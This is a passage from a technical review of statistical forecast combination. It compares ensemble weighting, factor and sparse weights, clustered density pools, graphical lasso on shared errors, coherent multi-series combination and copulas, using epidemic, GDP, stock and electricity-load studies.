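| Nation, 2022–23 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.32 | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| Nation, 2023–24 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Nation, 2024–25 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| States, 2022–23 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| States, 2023–24 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
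| States, 2024–25 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

At least one trained ensemble beat the unweighted median in every row, but nobody could have known in advance which one. At the national level, no trained ensemble beat it in all three seasons. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may remain the best choice until one trained method consistently does better.

The state forecasts look better than this conclusion suggests. Both versions with a two-week window beat the unweighted median in every season, by 2% to 13%, and none of the eighteen state results was more than 4% worse than it. The national results range from 20% better to more than three times worse. The derivation predicts a difference like this, because the national weights depended on a few weeks of one series, while the state weights used the same weeks in more than fifty places. The difference could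 also have other causes, because the state and national forecasts combined different sets of models, and weighted means did very badly for the nation in the first season, perhaps because a few extreme forecasts received large weights.

Frutos and colleagues did not test separate weights for each state, so their study provides no direct evidence about regional detail. Two to six weeks of data from one state would be very little for estimating such weights. Of the three influenza studies, only the one by Reich and colleagues compared regional weights with shared weights.

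Even shared weights need some past outcomes, and the trained ensembles for hospital admissions could not start until six weeks into each season because the set of models changed every year. *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* introduces epiFFORMA, which avoids this delay. It is trained on a large library of simulated outbreaks to learn which models do well on series with particular features, and it then weights the models in a real outbreak according to the features of that series. For several current and historical diseases, it was more accurate and more stable than equal weights. It borrows more than any of the other methods, since its weights need no past outcomes from the series being forecast. How well it works for a new disease depends on whether the simulated outbreaks resemble the real one.

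## Dependence between forecasters, between errors and between outcomes

Forecasters who read the same statistics issue similar forecasts. A forecaster who is too optimistic about Norway is probably too optimistic about Sweden as well, and a recession in one country often spreads to its neighbours. Several methods model these relations directly instead of linking the weights of different series.

### A few factors in place of many forecasters

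A central bank may run a hundred models of the same variable, far too many for a regression with a separate weight on each. Chernis replaced the forecasts with a few factors that summarise them. For one series, with the latent forecast values of all $J$ forecasters in the vector $x_t$, the model is

$$x_t=\Lambda f_t+\nu_t,\qquad y_t=\gamma_0+\gamma'f_t+e_t .$$

The factors $f_t$ describe what the forecasts have in common in quarter $t$, whereas weight factors describe how the weights drift. Chernis solves the first equation for the factors and substitutes the result to get the weights on the individual forecasts, $\Lambda(\Lambda'\Lambda)^{-1}\gamma$. With one factor and loadings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for three forecasters, the weights on forecasts rescaled to a common mean and variance are 0.53, 0.53 and 0.18 times $\gamma$. The third forecaster gets a small weight because it seldom agrees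 with the other two, and its weight would be just as small if it were the most accurate. Past outcomes mainly determine $\gamma$, which scales all the weights together.

Chernis compared these weights with sparse ones, which are close to zero for all but a few forecasters. The sparse weights come from a shrinkage prior, $\theta_j\sim N(0,\kappa\psi_j)$. A small $\kappa$ pulls every weight towards zero, and a large $\psi_j$ weakens that pull on forecaster $j$'s weight.

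The first test combined density forecasts of Canadian GDP growth from 98 models, covering 2005 to early 2021, with a new forecast every two weeks during the 24 weeks before each official release. The second used the European Central Bank's survey to forecast euro-area growth a year ahead, with either the 14 most regular forecasters or a wider panel of about 35. In the table, the factor model has two factors, and the last column shows the dynamic regression of McAlinn and West.

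| CRPS | Sparse, constant | Factors, constant | Sparse, drifting | Factors, drifting | Dynamic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 24 weeks before release | 2.67 | 2.77 | 2.62 | 2.57 | 2.77 |
| Canada, 16 weeks | 1.53 | 1.86 | 1.55 | 2.23 | 1.72 |
| Canada, 8 weeks | 0.79 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 1.28 | 0.89 |
| Canada, 2 weeks | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Euro area, about 35 forecasters | 1.37 | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.33 |
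| Euro area, 14 forecasters | 1.22 | 1.17 | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.32 |

Sparse weights clearly outperformed factor weights in the middle of the Canadian forecast cycle, by 25% at eight weeks. Canada publishes a monthly GDP figure that strongly predicts the quarterly one, so the models that use it well probably become more accurate than the rest once it arrives. A factor for what all 98 models have in common dilutes the better models. Six months before the release, the models have little information, and the factor weights did slightly better. They also did 4% better among the 14 regular euro-area forecasters.

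Sparse weights can produce poor combined forecasts when a heavily weighted forecaster drops out or forecasts badly. During the euro-area debt crisis, a forecaster with about 75% of the weight left the survey for a few quarters. Chernis filled the gap with the long-run distribution of growth, and the combined forecast got worse. In the pandemic, a forecaster with close to 70% of the weight forecast very poorly. The factor weights were more even, so neither episode worsened their combined forecasts as much.

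Letting the coefficients drift made the survey forecasts worse under both methods. The drifting intercept followed past growth almost exactly, and the weights on the forecasters shrank to nearly zero. The intercepts in Kobayashi and colleagues' factor model also drift quickly, so its users should check for the same problem.

Factors over forecasters reduce the number of coefficients but don't connect related series. With one factor and an intercept per country, the growth application would have 36 moving coefficients instead of 90. The loadings would be fairly easy to estimate because they depend mostly on the forecasts and hardly on the outcomes. A surprise in Norway would still not affect the weights for Sweden.

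### Clusters of densities

Factor weights like Chernis's can be negative. In *A Flexible Predictive Density Combination Model for Large Financial Data Sets*, Casarin, Ravazzolo and colleagues (2022) combine almost a thousand densities using positive weights that sum to one, as in a linear pool. They forecast the daily return on the S&P 500 index of US shares from models of 496 individual stocks. Each stock has two GARCH models, in which a day's variance depends on the previous day's variance and surprise. One has normal errors and the other has fatter-tailed Student-t errors.

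Every day, a clustering algorithm sorts the normal densities into a high-variance and a low-variance group, and the Student-t densities into groups with fatter and thinner tails. Stocks can change groups from one day to the next. Each cluster $c$ has an unobserved score $v_{ct}$ that follows a random walk, and the softmax formula turns the four scores into cluster weights $z_{ct}$. Each density $j$ in cluster $c$ then gets the weight

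$$w_{jt}=\frac{z_{ct}}{n_{ct}},$$

where $n_{ct}$ is the number of densities in the cluster. Four random walks therefore drive about a thousand weights. The cluster weights act as factors, and the loadings, $1/n_{ct}$, are known once the clustering is done. Dividing by $n_{ct}$ stops a large cluster from dominating through numbers alone. If two clusters each have a weight of 0.3, a density in a cluster of 400 gets 0.00075, and one in a cluster of 50 gets 0.006.

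To draw from the combined distribution, a computer picks a density with these probabilities, draws a value from it and adds an error whose variance changes over time. A large error variance means that none of the models fits the data well. Casarin and colleagues plot this variance as a measure of "incompleteness". It rose by 500% in February and March 2020.

The test covers 629 days from January 2019 to June 2021. The last column gives the share of days on which the return fell below the forecast's 0.05 quantile. This share should be 5%.

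| | Root mean squared error | Log score | CRPS | Days below the 0.05 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered combination | 1.509 | −1.37 | 0.557 | 5.0% |
| Normal GARCH on the index itself | 1.513 | −1.53 | 0.638 | 5.7% |
| Student-t GARCH on the index itself | 1.525 | −1.42 | 0.649 | 3.5% |
| Equal weights on all the stock models | 1.522 | −14.30 | 0.804 | 32.1% |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.525 | −21.10 | 0.822 | 32.5% |

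The clustered combination lowered the CRPS by 13% relative to the best rival but barely changed the point forecasts. Casarin and colleagues say the other two combinations scored poorly because they lack weights that learn over time.

The equal-weight result looks odd, though, because returns fell below the pool's 0.05 quantile on a third of all days. The median stock had a daily standard deviation of 1.8% over the whole sample, compared with 1.1% for the index, so an ordinary pool of the stocks' densities should be too wide, and returns should rarely fall below that quantile. Perhaps the benchmark averaged one draw from each stock, which would cancel most of the noise and make the distribution far too narrow. The test also has no version with the changing error variance and fixed cluster weights, so the gain may come from the error term rather than the weights.

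The method uses hundreds of related series to forecast one outcome. Forecasting the 496 stocks themselves would require a set of cluster weights for each stock, and nothing in the model would link these sets.

### Mistakes that forecasters share

Similar forecasts matter for the weights only if the forecasters also make similar errors. Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, therefore put the factors in the errors. They noticed that the professional forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey tend to be too high or too low together. For one series, after subtracting each forecaster's average error, they write

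$$e_t=Bf_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \Sigma=B\Sigma_fB'+\Sigma_\varepsilon .$$

The factors $f_t$ are shocks that surprise all the forecasters, the loadings $B$ measure how strongly each forecaster's error responds, and $\varepsilon_t$ contains the forecasters' own mistakes. The best weights that sum to one are still $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1/(\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1)$.

If all the loadings are equal, any weights that sum to one leave the combined forecast equally exposed to the common shock, so the best weights depend only on the forecasters' individual errors. If those errors are independent and have the same variance, equal weights are best. Shared errors can therefore help explain why simple averages do so well.

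Unequal loadings allow some hedging. Suppose that each unit of a shock with variance 1 raises one forecaster's error by 1 and another's by 0.5, and that each forecaster's own mistakes have variance 0.1. The best weights are −0.33 on the more exposed forecaster and 1.33 on the other. Each unit of the shock then raises the combined error by only 0.33, and the combined error has variance 0.30, compared with 0.35 for the better forecaster alone.

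Lee and Seregina have 59 forecasters of growth but only 20 to 50 quarters in each estimation window, so the 1,770 variances and covariances in $\Sigma$ are hard to estimate. The graphical lasso, a standard tool for such problems, estimates $\Sigma^{-1}$ directly and sets many of its entries to zero. A zero entry means that two forecasters' errors are unrelated once the errors of all the others are known. The assumption that many entries are zero fails when a common shock affects all the forecasters, so Lee and Seregina remove the factors first, apply the graphical lasso to what remains and then combine the two parts.

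They also let the loadings and the remaining covariances change at estimated break dates. Data from before a break in the loadings get less weight, with the amount chosen by cross-validation, and a penalty keeps the covariance estimates before and after a break similar. This suits sudden changes better than a discount factor does, but each break leaves less data for estimation.

Their test covers euro-area growth, inflation and unemployment two quarters ahead, up to the end of 2022 or early 2023. For all three series, methods with factors in the errors beat those without. But a factor model without the zero entries was among the worst methods, so the factors alone were not enough. The version with breaks was always in the statistically best group for growth and inflation, which both changed sharply in the financial crisis and the pandemic. The simpler version did better for unemployment,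 which had no strong breaks. Equal weights were in the best group once, for unemployment with a 40-quarter window.

One weakness is that Lee and Seregina kept forecasters who had missed up to 45% of the rounds and filled the gaps with a machine-learning method. That method appears to have used the whole sample, in which case the weights contain some information from later quarters. The three series also have separate models, so a shared mistake about growth does not affect the weights for unemployment.

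### Using forecasts of the other series

Errors are related across series too. If a forecaster's errors for Norway and Sweden usually have the same sign, the forecaster's forecast for Sweden is useful when predicting Norway. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024), in *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series*, combine everything in one step. They stack all the forecasts in a vector $\hat y$, with $NJ$ entries if every forecaster covers every series, and treat each as the unknown outcome plus an error:

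$$\hat y=Ky+\varepsilon,\qquad \operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon)=W .$$

The matrix $K$ has a 1 in each row to match a forecast to its series. Forecasters can skip some series, in which case $\hat y$ is shorter. The best unbiased linear combination is the generalised least squares estimate:

$$\hat y^{c}=(K'W^{-1}K)^{-1}K'W^{-1}\hat y .$$

With one series, this reduces to the usual weights. With several series, the combined forecast for Norway can put weight on every forecaster's forecast for every country. Because the forecasts are unbiased, the weights on the Norwegian forecasts must sum to one, and the weights on the forecasts for any other country must sum to zero. Forecasts for Sweden therefore affect the combined forecast for Norway only when the forecasters disagree about Sweden.

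For example, let forecaster A's errors for Norway and Sweden both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Forecaster B's errors are independent of A's and of each other, with variance 1 for Norway and 0.1 for Sweden. The combined forecast for Norway is

$$0.71\,A_{\text{Norway}}+0.29\,B_{\text{Norway}}-0.51\,(A_{\text{Sweden}}-B_{\text{Sweden}}).$$

Suppose that A and B both forecast 2% for Norway, but A forecasts 3% for Sweden and B forecasts 2%. Since B is reliable about Sweden, A's Swedish forecast is probably too high. A's Norwegian forecast is therefore probably too high as well, and the combined Norwegian forecast falls to 1.5%. Its error variance is 0.29, compared with 0.50 when the combination uses only the Norwegian forecasts.

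This correction happens before any outcome arrives, whereas weight factors transmit information only after a forecaster has made an error. But the method can adjust for a forecaster who is getting worse on every series only by re-estimating $W$ on recent errors.

### Simplifying the covariance matrix

With 18 countries and 4 forecasters, $W$ would be a $72\times72$ matrix, and its sample estimate from 60 quarters of data would not be invertible. The usual fix is to multiply every covariance by a number between 0 and 1 and leave the variances unchanged. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo also consider setting whole groups of covariances to zero.

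| Assumption about the errors | Distinct entries, 18 countries and 4 forecasters | Other series' forecasts matter without accounting constraints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,628 | Yes |
| Uncorrelated between forecasters | 684 | Yes |
| Uncorrelated between series | 180 | No |
| All uncorrelated | 72 | No |

They recommend treating the errors of different forecasters as uncorrelated, which contradicts Lee and Seregina's evidence. The contradiction matters little if all the forecasters make the same mistake in a given quarter, because their forecasts shift together and the best weights don't change. The assumption does harm when only some forecasters share a mistake. In the growth test, three of the four forecasters were nearly identical regressions, and this method would treat them as independent.

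### Forecasts that have to add up

Some series obey exact accounting rules. National electricity use is the sum of regional use, for instance, but separate forecasts of the total and the regions rarely add up. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo write such rules as $Cy=0$ and adjust the combined forecasts to satisfy them:

$$\tilde y=\hat y^{c}-W_cC'(CW_cC')^{-1}C\hat y^{c},\qquad W_c=(K'W^{-1}K)^{-1}.$$

If the forecast for a total is 10 and the forecasts for its two parts are 4 and 5, the gap is 1. With uncorrelated errors that have variance 2 for the total and 1 for each part, the formula lowers the total by 0.5 and raises each part by 0.25, giving 9.5, 4.25 and 5.25. The total moves most because its forecast is the least certain. Even with a single forecaster, the adjustment can make every forecast more accurate. Growth rates in eighteen countries don't have to add up in this way, so the adjustment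 can't be used to improve forecasts of them.

In simulations with seven series, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo's recommended version came first in 51 of 54 settings with complete panels. In one setting, its mean absolute error was about 10% lower than that of equal weights when there were four forecasters but only 3% lower when there were twenty, because a plain average of twenty forecasts already cancels most of the noise. The simulations favour the recommended version because the simulated forecasters' noise was independent, as that version assumes.

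They also forecast 23 series of Australian electricity generation one to seven days ahead, with three statistical methods as forecasters. The table gives the average mean absolute error over the seven horizons, relative to equal weights.

| | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Best single method | 1.033 |
| Weights from each series' error covariances | 1.031 |
| Weights from each series' error variances | 0.997 |
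| Equal weights, then adjusted to add up | 0.993 |
| Variance weights, then adjusted to add up | 0.988 |
| Joint combination | 0.984 |

The joint combination was best at every horizon, but combining each series separately and then adjusting the results achieves most of its 1.6% gain. For one-day-ahead forecasts, a test for the best methods at the 95% level could not rule out equal weights in 87% of the series.

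### Italian electricity load

A later study found a larger gain. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2025), in *Energy load forecasting using Terna public data*, tried to improve the quarter-hourly forecasts of electricity use that Terna, the Italian grid operator, makes for seven zones. Their second forecaster predicted that each quarter-hour's load would equal the load at the same time on the previous day. They estimated the weights every day from the last four weeks and tested them on all 366 days of 2024.

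The simplified matrix $W$ kept the covariances between each forecaster's errors in different zones and between the two forecasters' errors in the same zone, and set the rest to zero. With seven zones and two forecasters, that leaves 63 of the 105 distinct entries. The national forecast is the sum of the zonal forecasts. The table gives the mean absolute error relative to Terna's.

| | Italy | North | Sicily | Sardinia | All eight series |
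|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous day's load | 4.67 | 5.78 | 3.12 | 2.23 | 4.32 |
| Equal weights | 2.54 | 3.07 | 1.71 | 1.29 | 2.32 |
| Separate variance weights | 1.000 | 1.003 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.991 |
| The same, adjusted to add up | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Joint weights | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.936 |

The joint weights cut Terna's error by about 6%, even though the other forecaster's error was more than four times as large. Separate weights cut Terna's error by only 1%. For Italy as a whole, the improvement on Terna was statistically significant in 72% of the day's 96 quarter-hours. Equal weights are usually a safe choice, but they performed very badly here because the two forecasters differed so much in quality.

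Such a poor forecaster can help because of the constraints on the weights. With two forecasters, the joint combination equals Terna's forecast minus a matrix times the differences between the two sets of forecasts, which are the changes in load that Terna expects from the previous day. The method therefore estimates whether Terna tends to predict changes that are too large or too small, and uses the expected changes in all seven zones to correct the forecast for each zone.

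Some of the gain may come from timing, because the combination uses the previous day's complete load and Terna may issue its forecasts before that is available. But the separate weights use the same information, so timing cannot easily explain their 5-point shortfall. The result is harder to extend to economic data because the samples are much smaller. Four weeks contain 2,688 quarter-hours for each zone, whereas the growth application starts with 60 quarters and has about ten times as many covariance entries to estimate.

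### Joining separate distributions with a copula

Both electricity studies produce combined point forecasts. Combining density forecasts separately for each series does not determine their joint distribution. A copula adds the dependence between series without changing the distribution of each one.

Let $F_i$ be the combined distribution function for series $i$, and let $\Phi$ be that of the standard normal distribution. The Gaussian copula draws normal variables $z_1,\dots,z_N$ with correlation matrix $R$ and sets

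$$y_i=F_i^{-1}\bigl(\Phi(z_i)\bigr).$$

The inner step turns $z_i$ into a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outer step finds the value of series $i$ at that quantile of its own distribution. Suppose growth in Norway and in Sweden each has a normal forecast with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Growth then falls below −1% with a probability of 6.7% in each country. The probability that this happens in both is 0.4% if the draws are independent and 3.5% under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.8. A Student-t copula makes extreme outcomes coincide even more often.

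*WIRED* (Vercellino, 2026) tested this approach with a software package of the same name. For each series, the package combines eight simple forecasters, such as a moving average and a resampling of past movements, in a linear pool, then joins the pools with a copula whose correlations come from past movements of the series. The first test used 360 simulated cases with four series each. The second used four European stock indices, with forecasts from eight dates at three horizons.

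The scores in the table are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. The variogram score compares the predicted differences between pairs of series with the actual ones, so it is more sensitive to dependence than the energy score, which extends the CRPS to vectors.

| | CRPS, simulated | Energy, simulated | Variogram, simulated | CRPS, indices | Energy, indices | Variogram, indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
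| WIRED | 6.50 | 14.97 | 9.55 | 16.47 | 35.71 | 13.84 |
| WIRED without a copula | 6.50 | 15.15 | 11.41 | 16.66 | 37.01 | 24.72 |
| Equal weights with the copula | 6.11 | 14.04 | 8.87 | 15.96 | 34.59 | 14.02 |
| Resampling with a Gaussian copula | 5.99 | 13.67 | 8.33 | 14.27 | 31.01 | 12.88 |

Removing the copula raised the variogram score by 19% in the simulations and by 79% for the stock indices. The CRPS hardly changed, as expected, because a copula doesn't alter the individual distributions; the small differences are simulation noise. The energy score rose by only 1% and 4%, so a user who looked at that score alone could easily miss the copula's benefit. Gaussian and Student-t copulas scored about the same, as did constant and changing correlations.

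WIRED's adaptive weights, by contrast, made the forecasts worse. Equal weights gave a CRPS 6% lower in the simulations and 3% lower for the indices, and resampling past movements did better still. The weight on forecaster $j$ is proportional to $e^{-\hat s_j/\tau}$, where $\hat s_j$ is a CRPS extrapolated from the forecaster's recent scores and $\tau$ is by default the standard deviation of these extrapolated scores. A forecaster one standard deviation better than average therefore gets 2.7 times the weight of a forecaster with an average score, even when the forecasters are almost equally good and the standard deviation is only 0.1% of the typical score.

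The benchmark also extrapolated from only two past scores per forecaster, which makes the predictions very noisy. Vercellino suggests pulling the weights more strongly towards equal ones. The poor result applies to this particular weighting rule, and a gentler rule with a longer record of scores could do better.

Estimating the correlations from past movements is reasonable for stock indices, whose movements are nearly unpredictable. Growth forecasts already account for some of the movement that countries share, so only the dependence between the remaining surprises matters. An analyst could estimate this dependence by recording where each past outcome fell within its forecast distribution and correlating those positions between countries.

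A copula of this kind could be added to the growth forecasts of Kobayashi and colleagues, who already turn their quantiles into full distributions. For eighteen countries, it would need 153 correlations. It would give sensible probabilities of joint recessions without changing any country's CRPS, but it would not improve the weights or stop the factors from overreacting to common shocks, because the model estimates both before the copula is applied.
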